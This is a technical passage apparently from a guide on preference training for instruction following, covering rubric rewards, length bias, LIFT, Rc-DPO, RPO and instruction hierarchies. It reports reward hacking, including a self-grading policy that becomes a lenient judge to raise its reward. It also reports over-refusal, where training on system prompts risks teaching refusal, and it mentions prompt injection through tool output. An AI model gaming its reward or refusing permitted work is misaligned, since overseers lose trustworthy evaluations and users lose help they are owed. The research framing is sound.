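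Expert-written rubrics can work with much less data. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by specialists. The model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, although the training data contained no conversations. The result comes from one training run, and the team works for Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data.

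Their procedure for testing a criterion is worth copying. The writer grades a response by hand and checks that the judge model gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart", so the writer had to specify that the rule meant poetic alliteration.

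Amazon rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, while Mehta and colleagues reward the share of criteria met. The number of criteria may explain why both choices worked. Suppose a policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently. With three criteria, about half of its responses meet them all, so a group of 16 responses almost always contains both successes and failures. With 20 criteria, only 1.2% of responses meet them all, and 83% of groups contain no successes. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses all receive the same reward, which is why long checklists need partial credit.

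### How rubric rewards fail

A rubric can leave out qualities that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class comparing responses without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Grading the listed items more accurately would not have fixed this, because the problem was what the rubric omitted.

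Adding more checklist items can also cause problems. When Chang and colleagues included desirable but optional content, with about ten items per prompt, the policy wrote long, redundant responses to satisfy as many items as possible. With only necessary items, its final responses became shorter during training.

Training with rubrics aimed at general quality can also make a model worse at following constraints. In *QUBRIC* (2026), rubric training raised the score on difficult user requests from 71.0 to 76.5 but lowered IFEval accuracy by 1.7 points. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Rubicon-Preview, a public model trained with rubrics, which improved on open-ended writing but declined on IFEval and IFBench. Training the same base model with both rubrics and programs improved its scores on every benchmark tested.

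A policy that grades its own responses can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. When Dash and colleagues used self-grading without safeguards, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, a pattern consistent with the model approving almost everything. Continuing to train the model on correctly labelled verdicts and penalising it for approving too much reduced the problem. With a separate judge, checklist rewards raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points.

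For explicit constraints, Liu and Wang offer a useful alternative to weights. They divide a rubric into hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score from 0 to 100. The total is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. The principles always add less than one point, so a response that breaks one more rule than another scores lower, however well it follows the principles.

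Suppose explaining vaccines and staying within 50 words are hard rules, and tone is a principle. The 82-word explanation meets one rule and can score at most 1.99, however formal it is. The 45-word explanation meets both and scores at least 2. The judge model can run Python to count the words, so a miscount is less likely to decide the result.

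## Training an assistant to keep to a requested length

A word limit is one of the easiest constraints to check, but ordinary preference training can make an assistant worse at keeping to it. Labellers and judge models often prefer longer responses, reward models amplify that preference, and optimisation then makes the assistant write more. This tendency is called length bias.

### How length bias grows

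The preference for longer responses in human labels is usually modest. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that always choosing the longer response would match about 57% of people's votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

Reward models exaggerate people's preference for longer responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained several on OpenAssistant, a public collection of responses ranked by people. People had chosen the longer response in 59.8% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct agreed with people's choice 95.5% of the time when the chosen response was at least 100 words longer, but only 9.1% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. Its overall accuracy was 62.8%, only three percentage points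 better than always picking the longer response.

This sensitivity to length did not help the reward models enforce limits. When two responses meant the same thing and only one kept to the limit in the prompt, reward models built on six starting models picked the right one between 49% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing.

The clearest evidence about optimisation is now dated and comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band to see how much of the gain came from anything other than length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

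| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before PPO, as decided by simulated judges that may themselves favour longer responses. Even so, it is striking that a formula that took no account of content did about as well as a trained reward model.

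In 2026 the direction of length bias is harder to predict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. A newer model from Ai2 picked the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. Most of the judge models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

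### The trouble with a general length penalty

One way to shorten responses is to subtract a little reward for every token. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused both changes. The researchers suggest that it discouraged hedging, which adds words and tends to get lower scores from reward models anyway. They tested only one policy and one reward model, but the drop in accuracy is large enough to justify caution with length penalties.

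A general penalty also applies equally whether the user wants 50 words or 500, so it can't teach the assistant to follow a limit.

### One pair under three prompts

Suppose that a labeller compares two responses to "Explain how vaccines work". One has 180 words and the other 90, and the labeller prefers the longer one because it explains more. Adding a limit to the prompt can reverse that label:

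| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how vaccines work | 180 words | 90 words |
| The same, in at most 190 words | 180 words | 90 words |
| The same, in at most 100 words | 90 words | 180 words |

As with the swapped pairs for reward models, no fixed preference fits all three labels. A policy that ignores the limits has an average loss of at least 0.64, only slightly below the 0.69 for guessing. The 190-word limit also penalises the shortcut of treating every "at most" as a request for a short response.

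### Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning

Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, build such examples automatically from ordinary preference pairs. Their method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), takes every limit from the lengths of the two responses, so nobody has to write or label anything new:

1. Discard pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than 10 words.
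2. Make one copy of each remaining pair with a limit 10 words above the longer response. Both responses obey it, so the label stays the same.
3. Make another copy with a limit drawn at random from between the two lengths. Only the shorter response obeys, so it becomes the chosen one, whatever the original label.
4. Train with ordinary DPO on the original pairs and both sets of copies.

For the vaccine pair, step 2 gives a limit of 190 words, and step 3 might give 100 or 175. With a limit of 175, the rejected response is only five words over. The original pairs stay in the mixture so that the assistant still learns what to do when a prompt sets no limit.

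The team started with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant. Discarding 223 left 2,977, which yielded 5,954 pairs with limits. The longer response had won in 1,894 of the 2,977, so step 3 should reverse that many labels. (The paper's appendix gives 1,083, which is the number of pairs that the shorter response had won.)

Yuan and colleagues tested the result by adding a length limit to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of 2024, and that answer also served as the baseline. A response over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a judge model compared it with the baseline.

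| Starting model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| | DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 135 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 2.7% | 14.2% | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 202 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 153 |
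| Llama 3 8B, instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 143 |
| | LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 161 |

LIFT-DPO more than halved the violations while lengthening the average response by 18 words, so the model was using the length that each limit allowed. The length penalty shortened responses without adapting them to the limits. With every limit cut to a tenth of its original size, the base Llama 2 model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT version broke fewer than 10%.

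After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the same data, with the length limits included, the two Llama 2 models still exceeded the limit on 46.7% and 50.5% of prompts. DPO reduced those figures to 7.1% and 2.7%. This is some of the most direct evidence that comparisons can teach a constraint that models largely fail to learn from demonstrations.

The training also helped with limits expressed in other wordings and units. On IFEval's sentence limits, the base Llama 3 model's violation rate was 48.5% with DPO and 22.7% with LIFT-DPO, although the test has only 22 such limits. A version of the method with minimum lengths reduced violations of "at least" limits from 19.8% to 3.2%.

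Results on ordinary prompts were more mixed than the paper's description of "no performance degradation" suggests. The base Llama 3 model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 13.9% to 15.7%, but the Llama 2 chat model's fell from 23.3% to 20.5%.

### Comparing one response under two prompts

LIFT has to overrule the labeller whenever the better explanation is too long. Cai and colleagues argue that this teaches obedience at the expense of quality. In their alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), the extra comparisons keep the response fixed and change the prompt:

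| Response | Prompt that should give a higher score | Prompt that should give a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words (originally chosen) | No limit | At most 100 words |
| 90 words (originally rejected) | At most 100 words | No limit |

The 180-word response suits the plain prompt better than the prompt with a length limit, which it exceeds. The 90-word response gets extra credit for meeting an additional requirement.

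Call the plain prompt *x*, the version whose limit the chosen response *y*_w breaks *x*₁, and the version whose limit the rejected response *y*_l meets *x*₂. The loss for the extra comparisons is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*₁, *y*_w)) − λ log σ(*r*(*x*₂, *y*_l) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

where λ balances the two parts. The reward model trains on these together with the original pairs. Each difference involves a single response, so any credit that the response gets for its length or fluency under every prompt cancels out, and only the limit can account for the difference. The original pairs contain no added limits and continue to teach quality.

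Suppose that training produces these scores:

| Response | No limit | At most 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 90 words | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Without a limit, the longer response leads by 0.5. With the limit, the longer response loses 1.3 and the shorter one gains 0.4. The shorter one now leads by 1.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.2, although no training example compared the two responses under that limit.

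Both halves of the loss are necessary. A reward model trained only on the comparisons for chosen responses could learn that any length limit lowers the score, and one trained only on the comparisons for rejected responses could learn that any length limit raises it. When the team removed either half, accuracy on the length test fell to between 33% and 46%, which is worse than guessing.

The DPO form, Rc-DPO, follows the usual derivation with the roles of prompt and response exchanged. Both prompts share a response, so the term that cancels now depends only on the response. The loss becomes

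−log σ(β log[π(*x*, *y*_w) / π_ref(*x*, *y*_w)] − β log[π(*x*₁, *y*_w) / π_ref(*x*₁, *y*_w)]) − log σ(β log[π(*x*₂, *y*_l) / π_ref(*x*₂, *y*_l)] − β log[π(*x*, *y*_l) / π_ref(*x*, *y*_l)])

In this formula π(*x*, *y*) is the probability of the prompt and the response together, whereas ordinary DPO uses only the probability of the response given the prompt. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the probability of the prompt's wording, which does not help the model keep to the requested length. Much of this side effect probably cancels, because one half of the loss makes prompts with limits less likely and the other half makes them more likely.

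### Results on length bias and obedience

Cai and colleagues measured length bias by having GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response shorter and once with it longer. Ordinary reward models picked the better response 54% to 61% of the time, and Rc-BT models did so 70% to 73% of the time. On the length test, where ordinary models had scored near chance, Rc-BT models scored between 85% and 93%.

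The team then trained policies and compared them with LIFT-plus, its own extension of LIFT that adds minimum limits. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval prompts with maximum limits, which averaged 180 words. A win means that GPT-4o preferred the response to the one from the model before DPO.

| Starting model | Training | Within the limit | Average words | Wins with a limit | Wins without a limit |
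|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% | 46.3% |
| | LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% | 40.2% |
| | Rc-DPO | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% | 58.1% |
| Instruct | DPO | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| | LIFT-plus | 100% | 35 | 1.0% | 47.9% |
| | Rc-DPO | 100% | 90 | 64.7% | 64.3% |

LIFT-plus met nearly every limit by writing almost nothing. LIFT's data could teach a model to do this. By the counts above, the shorter response is the chosen one in 4,060 of the 5,954 pairs with limits, so a policy that always favours the shorter response when there is a limit would be right 68% of the time.

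Yet Yuan and colleagues' own models averaged 140 to 161 words on much the same test. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training and kept the one with the best win rates on prompts with and without length limits, which would have ruled out a model that writes seven-word answers. That may explain much of the disagreement, though LIFT-plus also differs from LIFT in its data.

Rc-DPO's win rates also warrant some caution, because GPT-4o's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion and the Rc-DPO version of the instruct model on average used only half the words it was allowed.

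### Choosing a method for each kind of limit

| | LIFT-DPO | Rc-BT and Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Preference pairs that differ by at least 10 words | Ordinary preference pairs |
| New responses or labels | None | None |
| Training set | Nearly three times as large | About twice as large, by the team's estimate |
| Loss | Ordinary DPO | A new loss for the added comparisons |
| Largest model in the experiments | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
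| Limits in the experiments | Maximum and minimum | Maximum and minimum |

LIFT-DPO is easier to try first because it changes only the data. Rc-BT is the better candidate for developers who need a reward model or whose LIFT-trained assistant writes too little. It also seems to work with fewer extra comparisons. With 40% of them, reward models built on two Qwen models achieved more than 60% of the full gain in quality accuracy. Developers can also build pairs by hand, as in the Index SLM project.

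Neither paper trained on ranges, but the same pairs could be used for this. The 90-word explanation would be preferred for "between 80 and 120 words", and the 180-word one for "between 150 and 200". A range also prevents the model from meeting the limit by writing as little as possible, since a seven-word response fails both instructions.

Meeting an exact word count is much harder for models than staying under a maximum. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models length constraints of 16 to 8,192 words and scored them out of 100. Nineteen models scored above 90 on maximum limits, but only three reached 60 on exact counts. Models miss exact counts partly because their estimates of how much they have written are inaccurate. When the team asked for a word count at the end of each response, one model repeated the number in the instruction, whatever the true length. Reasoning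 models could draft, count and revise, which helped with short texts but not with long ones.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. A preference pair can mark a miscount as worse, but it teaches counting only indirectly. For exact lengths, it is probably more effective to let the assistant count a draft with a tool, or to reward it with a verifier during reinforcement learning.

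### Testing obedience without rewarding empty brevity

The seven-word assistant would rank near the top if assistants were judged only by violation rate. The simplest correction is Yuan and colleagues' rule, under which a response over the limit loses and a response within it must still beat a good answer that also obeys the limit. Under such a rule, a sound 95-word explanation would beat both the 180-word explanation and "Vaccines prevent disease".

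A general win rate adjusted for length is no substitute for testing whether an assistant keeps to a requested length. Yuan and colleagues found that one model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29% when they changed only the length they asked for.

It also helps to report how far responses are from the limit, and in which direction. *LIFEBench* defines length deviation as

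(actual length − requested length) / requested length

For a request of exactly 100 words, the 90-word explanation has a deviation of −0.1 and the 180-word one 0.8. Averaging deviations can mislead, because a response that is 50% too long and another that is 50% too short average out to zero. The benchmark therefore also converts each deviation *d* into a score of 100 × e^(5*d*) when the text is too short and 100 × e^(−2*d*) when it is too long. The 90-word explanation scores 61 and the 180-word one 20, while a text of 110 words would score 82. The designers penalised short texts more because they reasoned that a user can delete extra words, which is sensible for an essay but not for a form that cuts off the text.

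The test prompts should ask for the same task at several lengths, such as 50, 100 and 200 words, to show whether responses grow with the limit. They should also include minimum limits, ranges and prompts with no limit, and vary the wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared six ways of asking for an exact word count and found that models complied less often with negative phrasings such as "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words". The same change had little effect when prompts asked for a range of 8 to 12 words.

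Developers should decide in advance how to count length, and they should test the judge model. They can give it pairs where one response is the other plus filler, and pairs where one response is missing necessary content. A usable judge should prefer the response without filler in the first kind of pair and the complete response in the second. In *Judging the Judges*, all five models were 88% to 100% accurate on pairs with missing content, but some still preferred responses with filler.

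Finally, asking the model a short set of factual questions before and after training would catch the kind of damage Lamparth and colleagues found, where responses became shorter as planned but more of them were wrong.

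## Training for tone, role and standing rules

A clinic's system prompt might tell an assistant to write formally, act as a receptionist and leave medical questions to the nurses. No program can fully check rules like these. Formulas for formality count parts of speech, so a slangy sentence full of nouns can pass. Judge models were also weakest on style constraints and system prompts in IF-RewardBench, and people often disagree about tone, as they do about length and format. The assistant must also follow the rules over many turns in which the user never mentions them.

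### Finding the turn that teaches something

Suppose the clinic's system prompt tells the assistant to write formally, and to refer any question about side effects to a nurse without discussing it. A user then sends three messages:

| Turn | What the user asks | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the flu vaccine works | A formal explanation |
| 2 | Whether people need it every year | A formal answer |
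| 3 | In slang, whether it is normal that a friend felt awful after the jab, and for an appointment on Friday | A formal response that refers the question to a nurse and offers an appointment |

If the assistant writes two responses at turn 1 or 2, both will probably be formal and avoid side effects. A labeller can still prefer one, but the label will reflect detail or phrasing. The third message puts pressure on both rules at once, and two responses might differ like this:

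> **Response A.** A nurse can answer questions about reactions to the vaccine and will telephone you on request. Appointments are available on Friday at 10.00 and 14.30.

> **Response B.** Feeling rough for a day or two is totally normal, so don't worry! Want me to grab you a slot on Friday?

This is the useful pair, with A chosen and B rejected. A labeller who saw only the last message would probably pick B, because it answers the question and matches the user's style. Labellers therefore need to see the system prompt, and the training example has to include it.

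The assistant might also reply, "I am unable to assist with this request." That is formal and avoids the forbidden topic, but it ignores the appointment, so it should also rank below A. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) states the general principle that when part of a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, the model should reject that part and still help with the rest.

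If the assistant had slipped into slang at turn 2, a formal response at turn 3 would show it how to recover. DPO treats the earlier turns as part of the prompt, so the loss does not directly reinforce the slang.

### How Meta collected steerability data for Llama 3

Meta used this kind of conversation in 2024 to train Llama 3 for what it called steerability, meaning that developers and users can direct how the model behaves. Annotators wrote system prompts about response length, format, tone and persona, then talked with the models and judged how consistently the responses followed those instructions as the conversation went on.

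In Meta's general procedure for collecting preferences, annotators compared two responses at each turn, usually from different models, and rated how much better the preferred one was. They could also edit the preferred response, and the edited version then ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Editing suits tone because changing one informal phrase produces a pair that differs in little else. Meta then split each conversation into one example per turn.

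One of Meta's example system prompts tells the model to act as a cheerful meal planner for a family of seven. It should plan two or three days at a time, default to three if the user doesn't say how many, and ask for approval. It should write a grocery list only after the user approves the plan. An annotator who stops after the first plan never tests the grocery list rule, so the rules a model can learn from the data depend on how long the conversations are.

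Meta used the steerability data to train the reward model, which then picked the best of several sampled responses (rejection sampling). It also used the data in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For reward modelling and DPO, it kept only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This removes doubtful labels, but it may also remove pairs in which one response has a single small lapse in tone. In describing its steerability work, Meta does not report the effect of this data separately, so Llama 3 is better evidence of how a large developer collects such data than of how well the data works.

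### Reverse Preference Optimization

It is hard to find a response that obeys several standing rules at once. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* sampled five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. For 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, the samples yielded a preference pair whose chosen response obeyed every constraint. This fell to 23% for prompts with five or more. The usual alternative is to choose the response that meets more constraints, even though the rejected response may obey a rule that the chosen one breaks.

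The method, RPO for short, avoids this by reversing the constraints that a response breaks. The full procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini expands short descriptions of real custom chatbots into full profiles, each with 6 to 12 constraints. This produced 30,000 system prompts, although the team used only about 2,500 to build its training data.
2. A model playing a user talks with a model playing the chatbot for up to five turns. The simulated user sees the constraints and asks questions designed to test them.
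3. At each turn, the assistant to be trained writes five responses, and GPT-4o-mini judges each one against every constraint.
4. Any two responses that differ on at least one constraint become two preference pairs. Each response is the chosen one once, under a system prompt altered to suit it.
5. The assistant trains on the pairs with a version of DPO that demands a larger margin when the responses differ on more constraints.

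Suppose that at the clinic one response is formal but discusses side effects, while another is chatty but avoids them. Each obeys one rule, so counting constraints gives a tie and no pair. RPO gets two pairs from them:

| Rules after reversal | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Write formally; discuss side effects | Formal, discusses them | Chatty, avoids them |
| Write informally; do not discuss side effects | Chatty, avoids them | Formal, discusses them |

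The chosen response now obeys both rules and the rejected one breaks both. The same responses swap labels, as in IOPO. The loss is

−log σ(*m* − γ*g*)

where *m* is the usual DPO margin, *g* is the number of constraints on which the responses differ, and γ is a constant, which the team set to 0.05. Here *g* is 2, so the offset is 0.1.

The team tested RPO on SysBench, which has 500 five-turn conversations with system prompts, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An "unbroken run" is the average share of a conversation that the model completes before it first breaks a rule.

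| Training | SysBench, all rules met in a turn | SysBench, unbroken run | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 28.6 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.8 | 32.7 | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 66.7 | 40.4 | 74.6 | 58.5 |
| RPO | 71.3 | 47.0 | 77.5 | 60.6 |

Averaged over each benchmark's measures, RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. RPO trained on four times as many pairs, because it can use responses that DPO has to discard. When both methods trained on 5,000 pairs, RPO still led by about 3.7 points on SysBench. Setting γ to zero reduced the 4.6-point advantage to 2.9, so most of the gain comes from reversing the constraints and the rest from the larger margins.

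RPO improved obedience throughout the conversation but did not slow its decline from turn to turn. On Multi-IF, accuracy fell by about 17 points between the first and third turns both before and after RPO training. The training conversations may be partly responsible, because they gave the assistant little practice in recovering from serious lapses. To limit violations in these conversations, the team repeated the constraints after each user message when generating the history, and dropped conversations whose responses still broke more than a fifth of the constraints after revision.

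Reversal is also less reliable for tone and role than for length. In a sample of 500 reversed constraints, annotators judged 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong, 8.4% unacceptable and 2.4% impossible to reverse. One constraint judged impossible to reverse named high school girls as the audience. In one slightly wrong case, GPT-4o-mini changed a requirement for a professional tone to permission to be casual and encouragement to use slang. A neutral response that was not quite professional could fail both rules.

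Developers who use RPO should exclude safety rules before the reversal step. The team gives the example of a medical assistant that must tell users with heart attack symptoms to seek proper care. The opposite rule would be easy to write, but training on it would reward the assistant for leaving that advice out.

### Changing the tone without changing anything else

A response can adopt the requested tone but also change something it should have kept the same. If the clinic asks for a more formal version of a leaflet, the assistant may also make it harder to read. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measured these unrequested changes separately from failure to make the requested change.

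They asked models to rewrite texts and scored four attributes with formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text becomes a point with one coordinate per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The request defines a target point, and the steering error is the distance between that target and the rewritten text. The researchers divide this error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the change requested.
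- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, as a share of the change the model made. It measures side effects.

Suppose the clinic wants formality to rise by 0.4 and reading difficulty to stay the same. The assistant raises both by 0.3. Formality is 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

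The real results are close to that. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fewest side effects of the Llama 3 models tested, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models were better at making the requested change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects barely improved. The pattern was similar for GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models up to mid-2025.

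When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, it usually made the text more formal too. Its median steering error rose from 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction to 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on requests about reading difficulty and formality. These are the average errors on 1,024 test requests:

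| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for the requested change only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled the side effects, and rewarding only their absence made the requested change less accurate. Rewarding both worked much better, although side effects ended slightly above their starting level. That comparison unfairly favours the untrained model, which copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases and so caused no side effects there.

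Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between the two kinds of combined request, from 0.114 to 0.005, but mostly because side effects got worse for one kind. They rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests to move both attributes in the same direction, and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

Preference pairs can teach a model an unwanted link between formality and difficulty if the formal response is always the harder one to read. To avoid this, developers can match the responses on other attributes and include prompts that ask for unusual combinations, such as a formal explanation that a ten-year-old could follow.

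### Tastes that differ between users

People who want different styles give conflicting labels to the same pair of responses. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much tastes vary. They estimated that an average user prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer no table and 46% dislike emoji. Training on pooled votes would therefore teach an assistant to use tables and emoji slightly more often, even though almost half its users would prefer that it didn't.

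Stating a preference in the prompt turns it into a constraint. In one study, researchers simulated 100 users and turned each user's strongest preferences into up to four instructions, such as keeping answers short or leaving out links. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without these instructions. Based on the estimated preferences, the intended user would pick the personalised response 68% of the time, compared with 49% for the average user. The instructions therefore made responses better suited to one person without making them better in general.

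The five other models in this experiment gave similar results, with predicted win rates between 67% and 71% against their own ordinary responses. However, win rates don't measure how often a model obeys, and no real users judged the personalised responses. The result also depends heavily on links. If nobody valued links, Gemini's predicted win rate would fall from 68% to 61%. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow stated tastes more closely.

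When labellers compare responses for preference data, they should put preferences stated in the prompt ahead of their own. A labeller who likes emoji should still mark down a response that uses them when the prompt forbids them.

### When instructions conflict

The clinic example assumes that the developer's rules outrank the user's wishes. Researchers call such an order of priority an instruction hierarchy. It usually places the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text that the assistant reads while working, such as web pages and tool output. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection.

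Many user requests that seem to conflict with the system prompt are compatible with it. *HIPO* (2026) contrasts two cases. In one, the system prompt forbids direct answers and requires the assistant to teach through questions, but the user wants a plain fact. In the other, the user wants advice about electric vehicles, and the system prompt only requires the response to offer options and explain the context, so the assistant can provide everything the user asked for. Training data needs both kinds of case, or the assistant may learn to treat a system prompt as a reason to refuse.

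DPO can directly teach a model to put the system prompt's instructions ahead of the user's. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built 9,544 pairs from simple text-processing tasks. In one, the instruction in the system prompt is to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case throughout the system prompt. Programs carry out both instructions, and the result of the system prompt's instruction becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. The dataset also includes examples with the two tasks swapped between the system prompt and the user, which reverses the labels, so the model has to learn to go by an instruction's source rather than its content.

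Users are unlikely to send an assistant such requests, but the training carried over to realistic conflicts on four benchmarks, which covered formatting rules, access controls and instructions hidden in tool results. The researchers divided each model's score under conflict by its score on the same task without conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. On tasks without conflicts, average performance rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few categories, a model trained on a mixture of conflict data did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that it had become too prone to respond as if there were a conflict. Chen and colleagues recommend adding examples without conflicts. They did not test attacks designed specifically against the trained models.

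Some violations are more serious than others, but ordinary DPO treats them alike. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use an offset in the loss, as RPO does, but base it on who gave the conflicting instructions. Their hierarchy has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4: platform policy, the developer's system prompt, the user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. If the instruction that should win comes from level *i* and the other from level *j*, the offset is

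0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*)

The middle factor grows with the distance between the levels, and the last one with the authority of the instruction that should win:

| Instruction that should win | Conflicting instruction | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policy | Tool output | 4.8 |
| Developer's system prompt | User's message | 1.8 |
| Platform policy | Developer's system prompt | 1.2 |
| User's message | Tool output | 0.3 |

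With β = 0.1, an offset of 1.8 means that the policy has to widen the difference in log-probabilities by 18 before the loss falls to 0.69, where standard DPO starts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the order of priority more often when trained with this method than with standard DPO, and it refused harmless requests half as often. The training data included about 2,000 pairs in which the lower-level instruction was harmless and the assistant should follow it. The offset doesn't depend on what the instruction is about, so a developer's rule against emoji gets the same offset as a rule about medical advice.

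### Harmful instructions

An order of priority determines whose instruction a model should follow, but that instruction may be harmful. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore make its output more or less harmful, depending on the instruction. InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxic language, but it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when a prompt asked for respectful language. With neither instruction, the two models were about equally toxic.

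The extra toxicity arose partly because labellers put helpfulness first during training. In the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, because those were what the team really cared about. Training therefore rewarded some responses that the evaluation would penalise. The team said that changing the order in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later work. It described the tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

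Harm is difficult to judge partly because it depends on context. A toxic message could hurt someone in a chatbot conversation, but it could also help train a filter that detects toxic messages. The team at first asked labellers whether each output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. The team replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether an output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

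Preference pairs can encode a more detailed order of priority if the prompts supply that context. For the clinic, the labels might be:

| System prompt | User's message | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer questions about side effects to a nurse | Asks about side effects | Refers the user to a nurse | Lists common side effects |
| No rule about side effects | Asks about side effects | Lists common side effects | Refers the user to a nurse |
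| Tell users that the vaccine has no side effects | Asks about side effects | Lists common side effects | Says there are none |

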